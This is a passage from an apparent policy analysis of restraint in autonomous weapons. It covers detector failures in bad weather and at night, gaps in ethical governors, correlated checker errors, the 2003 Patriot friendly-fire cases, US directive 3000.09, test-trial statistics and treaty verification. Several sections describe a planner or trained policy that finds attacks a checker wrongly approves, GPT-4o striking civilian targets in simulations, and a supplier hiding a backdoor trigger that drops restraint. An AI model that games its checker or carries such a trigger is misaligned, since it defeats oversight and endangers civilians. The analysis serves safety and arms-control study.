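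Weather has similar effects. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, trained detectors on simulated aerial images of a city. In clear weather, 75 per cent of one detector's reports were correct, and it found 62 per cent of the objects present. On the hardest mixture of rain, snow, fog, dust and leaves, these figures fell to 16 and 14 per cent. Detectors trained on one kind of bad weather did better on the mixture, but still found only about a quarter of the objects.

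An average accuracy score can hide the errors that matter most. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime road scenes and tested them in other conditions. Fog made almost no difference. At night, a combined accuracy score fell by 50 to 63 per cent, with drops of 22 to 34 per cent for cars and 77 to 88 per cent for buses. A weapon with the same pattern of errors would be worst at recognising buses, the vehicles most likely to hold many civilians.

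Engineers can prepare for a change they foresee. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) studied the detection of camouflaged military vehicles, for which real training photographs are scarce. They used image generators to add foliage and netting to pictures of uncovered vehicles. Training on these pictures raised a detector's accuracy score on real camouflaged vehicles by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. For camouflage designed to work against several kinds of sensor, the gain was only 4.4 points and required extra tuning on real examples. The test photographs were mostly ground-level close-ups, an easier view than a drone usually has.

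In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues, including researchers from the US Army's laboratory, also used generated images to help adapt aerial detectors to new regions. These methods are useful when engineers know what the new conditions will look like, but much less so when the change is one nobody expected.

### Confident mistakes

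Arkin's governor holds fire if the target's certainty value is below the threshold. This protects civilians when the classifier's score is low, but not when it wrongly identifies them as targets with a score of 0.97. The protection therefore depends largely on whether the classifier's confidence falls when its accuracy does.

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. According to the review *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), calibration often breaks when the setting changes and is hard to repair without labelled data from the new setting. An army rarely has labelled images of a battlefield it has not reached. Calibration can worsen sharply even in a simple task. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), the average gap between a digit classifier's confidence and its accuracy grew from about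 1.5 to 16.2 percentage points when the classifier was tested on digits from a different collection.

Some detectors stay well calibrated when conditions change. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, the calibration gap of three detectors from the widely used YOLO family stayed below 3 percentage points in every condition, while that of another detector, DETR, rose from 44 points in clear weather to 58 at night.

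But the well-calibrated detectors were not safe either. When one of them reported a person at night, it was right 78 per cent of the time, slightly more often than in clear daylight, but it found only 32 per cent of the people, down from 54 per cent. Calibration measures only the objects a detector reports, and a missed person has no score that could fall below a threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier experiments that changed conditions hurt detectors mainly by making them miss objects, and that thresholds tuned on familiar data do not guarantee any particular miss rate in new conditions.

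### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Engineers could add an alarm that stops the weapon when an input is unlike its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual alarms cannot do this reliably. One kind goes off when the classifier gives no label a high probability. But a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may give an aeroplane a high probability of being a dog, if the aeroplane shares the features that separate dogs from cats. Another kind goes off when the network's internal representation of an image is far from those of the training images. This fails when the network never learned the features that would distinguish the new object.

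In a test of alarms based on uncertainty with 14 image classifiers, the threshold was set so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed without triggering the alarm. On average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images passed too.

The obvious repairs help only partly. Larger models and more data improve the alarms slowly, and even with the largest model tested, no alarm using its features could reduce the error to 5 per cent. Combining several models gives a better estimate of how uncertain the label is, but training them on more familiar data raises their confidence even on objects absent from that data. Adding a class for "anything else" works if the examples in it resemble what the system later encounters. Training a classifier to be unsure about strange images reduced its accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar objects that merely looked different.

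That last result is a problem for weapons, because designers want a weapon to recognise a launcher under snow but stop when it encounters a kind of vehicle it has never seen. An alarm sensitive enough to stop it for the unfamiliar vehicle may also stop it when there is snow. These experiments used everyday images. An alarm that catches a third of unfamiliar objects is still useful, as long as nobody assumes a scene is familiar because the alarm hasn't gone off.

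### The hospital nobody saw

A governor can also approve an unlawful strike without any false detection. In Arkin's algorithm, a prohibition blocks fire only if the evidence generator has written the prohibition's predicates to shared memory. Suppose a convoy stops beside a hospital, but smoke hides the red cross and the map is older than the hospital. The generator writes "the target is discriminated" but never writes "the target is near a medical facility", so the prohibition does not block fire.

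If the software treats a missing assertion as false, as logic programs commonly do, the prohibition does not apply, but the order to engage enemy convoys still does. The search for a release point uses the same evidence, so it finds no hospital to avoid. The governor then approves the strike, having followed every rule. A proof about the rule checker would still hold, because it covers only cases where the predicates are true.

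A high confidence threshold protects civilians when the governor must recognise a target before permitting an attack, but it endangers them when the governor must recognise a protected person or place before forbidding one. With a threshold of 0.90, a vehicle labelled "launcher, 0.60" is safe from attack, but the rule gives no protection to a building labelled "hospital, 0.60". Designers should therefore set a low threshold for recognising protected people and places, and accept that the weapon will sometimes spare a warehouse it has mistaken for one.

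They can also add a third value, "unknown":

| What the weapon knows about the area | Missing counts as false | "Unknown" blocks fire |
|---|---|---|
| It contains a hospital | Block | Block |
| A search found no hospital | No block | No block |
| Smoke or an old map prevented a search | No block | Block |

This would stop the strike in the smoke. It helps much less if the weapon searches the area and misses what is there, because a detector that finds 32 per cent of the people at night cannot establish that a street is empty.

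Rules for catching a detector's mistakes have the same weakness. Ngu and colleagues added rules that discard suspicious detections, for example where a pedestrian and a vehicle overlap. On the hardest images, precision rose from 16 to 54 per cent, but recall fell from 14 to 13 per cent. The rules could remove false detections but not restore objects the detector had missed.

A trained policy has no readable rule for handling missing evidence. If most hospitals in its simulator had clearly visible red crosses, it may have learned that a scene without one is safe to attack. Engineers could hide some of the crosses during training to teach it caution, but they would then have to find out how it behaves when hospitals are concealed in ways the training did not include.

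### Restraint that does not carry over

Learned restraint can fail even when target recognition works. GPT-4o refuses most openly unlawful requests, but it struck civilian targets in Drinkall's simulations. The simulations described these targets, such as refugee camps, in plain words, so poor sensors did not cause the strikes.

In the WARBENCH experiment, some models' refusals depended on the region where a scenario was set. Shaya's networks learned the field instead of the vehicle, which suggests that a weapon's policy could easily learn this kind of shortcut.

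A governor with a rule against attacking refugee camps would have blocked every attack on them, as long as it received the same correct labels. The strongest argument for keeping written rules is that they apply the same way throughout a war when the labels are reliable.

### When the checker shares the controller's sensor

A checker seems to multiply safety. Take 10,000 situations in which an attack would be unlawful. The controller, which may be a trained policy, wrongly proposes a strike in 1 of every 100, or 100 times in all. The checker misses 1 unlawful attack in 100. If the errors are independent, only one strike gets through:

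10,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1

Now suppose that both use the same camera image. The controller's mistakes are no longer a random sample, because they happen mostly when the image is poor, and a poor image also misleads the checker. If the checker misses half of these cases, 50 strikes get through:

10,000 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 50

That is 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the checker relies on the same wrong label as the controller, it misses all 100 and adds no protection against this kind of error.

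Testing the two parts separately would not reveal the problem. If the checker misses 50 of the controller's 100 mistakes and 50 attacks in the other 9,900 situations, its overall miss rate is still 1 in 100. Engineers have to measure how often the checker fails *when the controller has failed*, which means testing both on the same scenes, including bad ones.

Shared errors can also come from sources other than sensors. Two classifiers from different companies may have learned from the same public images, and two units may load the same outdated map. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, also warn that an error in one component can cause errors in others, and that the chain of cause and effect is hard to trace.

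### Planners find the gaps

Even a checker with its own sensor is less reliable when the planner searches for plans that the checker will approve. Suppose a launcher stands so close to a hospital that no strike would be lawful. If the planner tries 1,000 combinations of approach and release point, and the checker wrongly passes 1 in 100, about ten plans get through. All of them are unlawful, and the planner chooses the best one.

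A planner can get an unlawful plan past the checker without being designed to deceive it, if it keeps searching for high-scoring plans and discarding those the checker blocks. Arkin's governor helps such a search by reporting which rule blocked an attack. This is useful when a lawful alternative exists, but when none does, the search can succeed only by finding an attack that the governor wrongly permits.

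Repetition also makes an unlawful attack more likely to get through. If the weapon proposes the same unlawful attack 20 times as it circles, and the checker has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving it each time, the chance of at least one approval is about 18 per cent. Training can increase the risk further if it rewards a policy for strikes that the checker approves, because the policy becomes more likely to approach targets in whatever way tends to win approval, whether or not the strike is lawful.

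A governor that searches for the least harmful release point can underestimate the harm of the strike it selects, because choosing the lowest estimate favors estimates that are too low. Suppose 100 release points would each kill three civilians on average, and the estimates are wrong by up to one death in either direction. The governor picks the point with the lowest estimate, which will be close to two, but a strike there would still kill three on average.

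How bad this is depends on why the checker fails. If it has the hospital's correct position from a map, it will block all 1,000 plans. The danger is greatest when the checker's approval depends on details the planner controls, such as the viewing angle, which made a large difference in Shaya's tests.

Designers can keep the checker's verdict out of the points used to train the policy, limit how many alternatives the planner may try, and test the checker on the plans the planner selects. They can also keep a refusal in force until a person lifts it or a separate source of evidence justifies lifting it, but one false alarm may then prevent an attack on a real launcher for the rest of the flight.

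### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defence system twice misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. Its software classified radar tracks using written criteria, which failed on objects they had not been written for. Patriot is neither an ethical governor nor a learned system, and its crews still decided whether to fire, but the errors show how written rules can fail in unforeseen conditions.

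On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad, covering the many available worldwide, and that the Tornado fitted them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

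The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no answer. The Tornado's transponder, which replies to such queries, had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery could not try another code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. Much of the unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

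This error was the reverse of the one with the unseen hospital. The software treated a missing reply as a sign that the aircraft was hostile, which helped to permit the attack. The rules worked as written. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement and had fired in "perceived self-defense".

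In April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of how people worked with the system, reports that the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook it for an Iraqi missile. Agreement between posts proves little if they rely on the same type of radar and the same criteria.

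American units in Iraq fired Patriots in 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, attributes much of this to there being few enemy missiles among many friendly aircraft. Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, but only nine of the engagements were against enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000. That rate would look excellent in a test, but with so few real missiles it was enough to make 18 per cent of the engagements wrong.

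Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had shown the army that the system misclassified tracks, but the problem was not fully fixed and the operators' training did not cover it. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system.

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the friend-or-foe system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, sharing radar tracks between units and giving operators more control. But operators are a weak safeguard if their information is bad. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 in the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. The two aviators ejected and survived, and a second missile narrowly missed another jet. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's friend-or-foe system and data link had been failing, and the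 sailors on watch did not know that the friend-or-foe system was down. The Navy still held the captain responsible, because other information should have stopped him. It also found that the friend-or-foe problem affected other ships, so a check by a second ship might not have been independent.

### Holding fire when unsure

The simplest remedy is to block attacks when there is doubt. Designers can do this by raising the confidence required to identify a target, treating missing evidence as "unknown", or adding an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. This suits an attacking munition, which can usually keep circling without endangering its own side's soldiers.

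A weapon that holds fire when its identification of a target is uncertain will let some valid targets go, especially in bad conditions, when nearly every identification is uncertain. An enemy could also create that uncertainty with smoke and clutter. In a defensive role, waiting can be deadly. The Ministry of Defence found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had delayed, but the same delay against a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the crew.

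A rule that acts only when there is doubt will miss confident errors. For example, a snow-covered lorry might score 0.97 as a launcher without setting off any alarm.

### Independent sensors

A second sensor helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. Infrared works in the dark, radar works through cloud, and a map of hospitals does not depend on the weather. Designers should combine these sources differently depending on what the weapon is checking for. It should attack only if every sensor confirms the target, but hold fire if even one detects a hospital.

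The extra equipment adds weight and expense, which matters in a small munition that an army wants to buy by the thousand. Requiring the sensors to agree also makes the weapon miss lawful targets, and letting any one sensor block an attack increases false alarms.

Different sensors will still share some errors. Changed conditions also cause problems for infrared. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) notes substantial shifts within and between infrared datasets collected by drones. No combination of sensors shows why a man is making a phone call. And if pickups that used to carry fighters now carry families, every sensor will still correctly detect a pickup.

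### Limits on place and time

A commander can also shorten the mission, which gives conditions less time to change. Suppose refugees enter a valley on average once every ten hours, at unpredictable times, and staff check the valley just before launch. The chance that refugees arrive during the mission is about 18 per cent if it lasts two hours and about 2.5 per cent if it lasts 15 minutes.

Limits on place work the same way. A weapon that may operate only over a particular trench line, in daylight and without snow, will meet fewer scenes that its engineers did not test. The corridors the Defense Science Board recommended would have helped protect returning aircraft even when their transponders failed.

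These limits are fairly easy to enforce, because a weapon can measure time and usually its position. But they also remove much of the appeal of autonomy. An army then needs recent reconnaissance and more launches to cover the same ground, and it cannot send the weapon to search deep behind enemy lines for a whole day. An enemy who learns the boundaries can stay outside them.

A small area does not correct a classifier that is wrong from the first minute. It also does not protect a family already in the valley whom staff missed when they checked it.

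### A governor over a trained system

The two kinds of restraint can partly make up for each other's weaknesses when a governor checks the proposals of a policy that has learned to avoid unlawful attacks. The governor can block an attack on a labelled refugee camp when the policy's restraint fails, and the policy may refrain from attacking in a situation that no written rule covers.

Adding a governor to a learned policy gives protection only if the governor has information that the policy lacks. It could have its own navigation receiver, its own clock, and a signed list of protected places that staff update before each launch. A governor that relies on the policy's labels provides little independent check, because it inherits any errors in them. Engineers should also test the policy with the governor switched off. Otherwise they may credit the policy with restraint that comes from the governor,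 as can happen when a policy is trained with a shield.

A force that uses both kinds of restraint has to build, test and update two systems, and each will stop some lawful attacks. If each stops 10 per cent of them, and their errors are independent, the two together stop 19 per cent. Commanders who lose that many lawful attacks will be tempted to lower the thresholds.

Combining the two is still better than using either design alone, because a rule about location and a trained judgement about a scene are likely to fail in different situations. But both would fail to protect a new field hospital that is missing from the list and hidden by smoke. The governor would have no predicate to block the strike and the policy would have no image of the hospital to respond to, so the hospital's safety would depend on whether a person who knows about it can still communicate with the weapon.

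## How restraint could be tested and inspected

Before a force relies on a governor, a trained policy or both, it needs to know whether the weapon holds fire in tests when an attack would be unlawful, and whether the weapons in the field still match the one it tested. Another state may want to know the same things, but it has to get the information from the owner, who has good reasons to keep it secret.

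### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of a bomb can mostly study its physical effects, such as how far its fragments fly and how close it lands to the aim point. An autonomous weapon also selects the target, so reviewers need to know how its software behaves.

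A military lawyer can review a governor's written rules, although she still needs test results for the predicates in them. To review a trained policy, she would have to rely on tests and on training records, such as the penalties and labels that the engineers used.

Article 36 sets no performance threshold, does not specify when a software update turns an old weapon into a new one, and does not require states to publish their reviews. Conn and colleagues propose that developers keep a file on every autonomous capability in a weapon, from design to deployment, but they expect most of these files to stay secret. A public database would list types of capability and their known risks. Outsiders could learn that facial recognition sometimes misidentifies people, but not whether a particular munition uses it.

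### The US directive

The United States has not ratified the Protocol but has its own policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

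Under the policy, as summarized in a Congressional Research Service primer (2026), testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. Senior officials review the autonomous weapons covered by the policy before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

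If machine learning changes how a system operates, the system must be tested again. This rule clearly applies to a retrained policy, but it is less clear whether it applies when staff lower a governor's confidence threshold between missions, which could change the weapon's behaviour just as much.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

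Some legislators worry that the new version will weaken testing. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned that weakening safeguards in the update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such incidents, hoping that host countries would then restrict American bases.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the review process into law. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft assigns much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. On 22 October, the Center for American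 Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill.

Outsiders can read the American rules for testing but learn little about the results. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied its autonomous weapons directive. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon places responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is legally sound, but operators can only meet that responsibility if somebody has tested the software well and told them what it gets wrong.

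### ASIMOV and the difficulty of a test

A pass rate means little without a measure of how hard the cases were. A weapon that makes no mistakes with warships on the open sea might make many with lookouts on street corners. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, is trying to measure that difficulty in a programme called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. DARPA's *ASIMOV* describes the programme's aim as creating benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of a possible use and the readiness of an autonomous system to perform in it.

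In its call for proposals, DARPA asked researchers to break ethical values down systematically, find ways to quantify them and build a prototype evaluation system. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach. Military Aerospace's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* points out that the contractors are building tests, not weapons. DARPA does not appear to have published any results, so it is unclear whether the contractors have found a workable scale.

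Measuring the difficulty of test cases separately is a good idea, because it would stop a supplier from raising a weapon's score with easy ones. But each case also needs a correct answer. Lawyers could agree on the answer for a soldier with his hands up, while they would often disagree about how many deaths are excessive, as the experiments on proportionality showed. In those cases, a benchmark would measure agreement with whoever wrote the answers.

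Testers who give a governor its facts as ready-made predicates test only its rules, while testers who use camera images also test its perception. If developers have seen the test cases, a trained policy can learn those cases instead of restraint in general, so testers would need to keep some of them secret.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose testers put a weapon through *n* independent trials in which an attack would be unlawful, and it holds fire every time. If the true chance of a wrongful attack is *p* per trial, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value left satisfies:

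(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a weapon completes a series of trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is therefore about 1 in 100. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if the weapon never fails, 47,000 if it fails once and 63,000 if it fails twice.

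The true rate may be far below the bound, but even 1 in 10,000 may not be good enough. If a force's munitions come across 200,000 protected people and vehicles during a war, that rate would mean about 20 wrongful attacks.

Testers can easily count too many trials. A flight over an empty range does not count, because the weapon has no chance to do wrong. Video frames from the same flight are not independent trials either, since they share the same light, weather and objects. If the weapon gets either every frame of a flight right or every frame wrong, 30,000 frames from 300 flights amount to only 300 trials, and the bound is 1 in 100.

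The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests. Suppose 600 of the 30,000 trials took place at night. For night attacks alone, the bound is 3/600, or 1 in 200, so a force that fights mostly at night cannot rely on the figure of 1 in 10,000. If there were no trials in snow, the tests give no bound for snow. An enemy makes the mismatch between the tests and the war worse by looking for conditions in which the weapon does badly.

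At 20 live flights a day, 30,000 trials would take more than four years. A simulator could run them much faster, but the trials would then only bound failures in the simulator. Conn and colleagues note a similar trade-off with test data, where more detailed datasets allow better tests but take more time and money to make. A sensible programme would probably use simulation to search for failures, and live trials to check whether the simulator predicts them correctly.

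The two kinds of restraint differ most in how much testing must be repeated after a change. If staff add a protected building to a governor's list, they can repeat the formal proof for the rules and keep their test results for perception, which has not changed. If engineers retrain a policy to avoid the same building, they may have altered its behaviour elsewhere, so strictly they need another 30,000 trials. Monthly updates would require about 1,000 trials a day. The governor loses this advantage whenever engineers retrain the classifier that supplies its predicates.

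### Reading rules and reading parameters

An inspector with access to a governor can read what it forbids. The inspector could compare the approved rule file with the current one and find, for example, that somebody switched off the protection of cultural property the day before a mission. A change log could show who did it. The log's reliability depends on its security, though, because a person with direct access to the memory might alter the rule without leaving an entry.

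Comparing two versions of a trained model may show that millions of parameters have changed, but not whether the weapon has become more likely to attack ambulances.

Researchers can study a model's internal activity with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect whether that activity contains some piece of information, such as the presence of a red cross. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. To check, researchers can suppress the corresponding activity and run the model again. If it starts proposing attacks on marked ambulances that it used to spare, its restraint depended on that activity in the scenes they tested. Other methods split the activity into thousands of simpler features and trace how some of them lead to a particular output.

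Methods for inspecting a model could reveal that it scored well on a test for a bad reason. For example, a model might spare only people with white flags, and a test would miss this if everybody in it carried one. But current methods explain only part of what a large model does, and they can't list all the conditions under which it will attack.

Trials and parameter inspections are poor at proving that a policy has no hidden behavior. A dishonest supplier could train a policy to drop its restraint when it detects one specific pattern on the ground. Thirty thousand ordinary trials would almost certainly not include that pattern, and an inspector who did not know what to look for could easily miss the trigger in the parameters.

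A governor does not escape this problem, because its perception is usually learned:

| Part of the weapon | What an inspector can read | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's rules | What each rule forbids or requires, and whether it is active | Whether the rules give the right answer in unusual cases |
| Governor's thresholds and damage limits | The numbers | Whether they suit this battlefield |
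| Governor's classifier | Training records, and parameters with little readable meaning | Whether its labels are correct |
| Trained policy | Training records, and parameters with little readable meaning | Whether it refrains from unlawful attacks, and for what reasons |

The network that supplies the governor's labels is easier to test than a trained policy, though it may be just as hard to interpret. A person can look at the same image and see whether the label is right. A policy's decision to keep circling is harder to check because it could have many causes, some unrelated to restraint.

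### The tested weapon and the fielded weapon

The owner of a weapon can check fairly easily whether its software has changed. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different code. Staff can record the code of the version they tested and, before launch, compare it with the code of the software on each munition. This check works equally well for a model's parameters and a rule file, because nobody has to understand the contents. The registry that Blycha and colleagues propose could store these codes.

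Identical software can still behave differently, because staff load new settings for each mission. They choose the area, the target classes, the confidence thresholds and the importance of each target. A governor that passed its tests with a threshold of 0.95 will allow attacks on many more doubtful targets at 0.80, and a rule can stay in the file after staff have switched it off. The hash must therefore also cover the settings. But a mission's settings will rarely match the tested ones exactly, so reviewers would need to approve a range, such as "no threshold below 0.95", and test the weapon at the riskiest end of it.

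These checks help a force know what it is launching, but they help a rival much less, as the physicist Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible*. Armed forces would regard inspection of their control software as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it and the inspectors found nothing wrong, the owner could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left. The change could be as small as the single minus sign that made one robot harmful.

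Militaries have good reason to keep the rules secret, because an enemy who knew them would know how to avoid an attack. An inspector can't trust the weapon's own computer to report its hash, because altered software could report the approved one. If inspectors could examine 300 munitions chosen at random from a large stock and found no alterations, they could conclude, by the same arithmetic as before, that fewer than about 1 per cent had been altered, but only as of the day of the inspection.

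Trusted hardware might close some of these gaps. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether devices designed to monitor AI chips in data centres could also work in military systems, or confirm that a particular drone is not a military one. It calls the idea "quite speculative" and notes that a state could stop the verification at any time. The arrangement might still last if both sides wanted it and each could stop too if the other did.

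Monitoring the computing power used for training is less promising. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) hypothesises that computing power tracks particular risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally. If so, limits on it could be enforceable. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which examines checks on large-scale AI, notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. For example, a classifier that recognises rocket launchers can be trained without a giant data centre.

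### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, avoid inspecting software in advance. They wrote for ICRAC and had in mind a treaty that bans most autonomous weapons but allows remotely controlled ones. Because the same drone could often do either job, they would check after an attack that a person had ordered it:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. The state keeps this record.
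2. A "glass box", a recorder with publicly known hardware and software, stores a hash of the record and the time of the command.
3. Immediately after the attack, the station sends the hash and the time to another glass box on the weapon, which has separately recorded when the weapon fired. The command must have come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically to collect the stored codes and check the boxes.
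5. If the organisation later has doubts about an attack, it asks the state for the original record, computes the hash again and compares the two.

The state has to hash each record before it knows which attacks will cause a scandal, so if it later alters the evidence, the hash will no longer match. The inspectors hold only the hashes, from which nobody can reconstruct the video.

In Altmann's later article, the organisation would wait, perhaps for months, until a record no longer mattered to the fighting before checking it. It would choose which attacks to check at random or because something looked wrong, such as a weapon reacting faster than a person could, or a swarm splitting into more groups than any plausible number of operators could control. A munition that destroys itself would send its data to the control station just before the attack. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible,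 because armed forces already record their remote attacks.

He offers the scheme as an answer to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body that called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". He agrees that advance checks are practically impossible but thinks later checks could be reliable enough. The scheme is a good partial answer for a treaty that requires human control of each attack, but nobody has yet shown that it would withstand a determined cheat.

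A hash proves that a record has not changed since someone sealed it, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. Staff could film an operator pressing a button that does nothing while software picks the target. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person, and Altmann lists cheating among the problems that still need systematic study. An attack by an unregistered weapon would leave no sealed record, so investigators would have to learn of it from witnesses, wreckage or the internet.

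Someone who stole the database of codes could also work out how often a force attacked, and when, because each code comes with a time stamp. The scheme therefore reveals a little more than its designers suggest when they write that a stolen database would contain only "strings of gibberish". Collecting the codes less often would reduce this risk, but would leave them in the state's hands for longer.

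The bigger limitation is that the scheme verifies human command, not lawful restraint. An operator can order the bombing of a hospital and leave a perfect record of the command. An autonomous weapon has no operator's command for the glass box to seal.

A state could adapt the idea by sealing the weapon's record of its decision: the images, the predicates, the active rules, the settings and the hash of the software. With a governor, investigators could rerun the rules on the recorded predicates to find out why the attack passed. They could then look at the images and judge whether "the target is near a medical facility" should have been true. With a trained policy, they could rerun the model and confirm that it proposes the same attack, but they would still have to work out why. The records of target selection in the Senate committee's draft would help with either kind of inquiry. However,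 a munition that has lost its link before it explodes would destroy its record.

### Why chemical weapons are easier to inspect

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has more tools, which are listed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). It classifies chemicals by their potential for misuse. Its inspectors visit declared production and storage sites, take samples and audit annual declarations against trade and facility records. A member state that suspects another of cheating can request a surprise inspection.

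Chemical weapons inspection depends on a physical substance. Inspectors can weigh a stock of nerve agent and watch its owner destroy it, and the owner would need ingredients, a plant and time to replace it. An army that deletes the autonomous targeting software from 10,000 drones in front of inspectors can restore it from a copy the same evening. The owner's plans also don't affect whether a chemical sample contains nerve agent, whereas the same drone may be autonomous on one mission and remotely controlled on the next.

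The contrast is only partial, because many chemicals also have peaceful uses, and autonomous weapons have physical parts that inspectors can count. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest treaty to verify, since inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and weapon mounts. But about 40 countries already own armed drones, and he doesn't expect those countries to give them up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years, though a lack of political will and the loss of secrecy are the likely obstacles. Such inspections are better suited to verifying a limit on the number of munitions than a limit on what their software may attack.

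Gubrud and Altmann argue that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive trials, which a state would find difficult to hide. That visibility favours careless states, because rivals would probably notice a programme of 30,000 live flights but could easily miss one that relied on a simulator or hardly tested its weapons at all.

Inspectors could check some limits on a weapon's sensors. A missile whose only sensor is a radio receiver cannot recognise people by sight, whatever software its owner loads, and an inspector could confirm this by opening the nose. Such an inspection would not help with the munitions that cause most concern, because a camera that can detect a rocket launcher under trees can usually also detect a person.

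## What governments' positions in Geneva imply for verification

Inspectors can open a missile's nose or collect sealed records of its attacks only if its owner has agreed. The main place where states could agree to this is the CCW talks in Geneva. Governments there have argued at length about definitions and duties but have hardly discussed verification, meaning how one state would check that another keeps its obligations. Their positions still matter for verification because every rule they propose would create an obligation that someone would have to check.

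### From informal meetings to a set of elements

In 2013 the CCW's parties asked their chair to convene informal meetings of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties set up a formal expert group in 2016, and in 2019 it agreed on 11 guiding principles. An attempt to move on to binding rules failed in December 2021 under the consensus rule, which allows a single country to block a decision. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, names the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the opponents.

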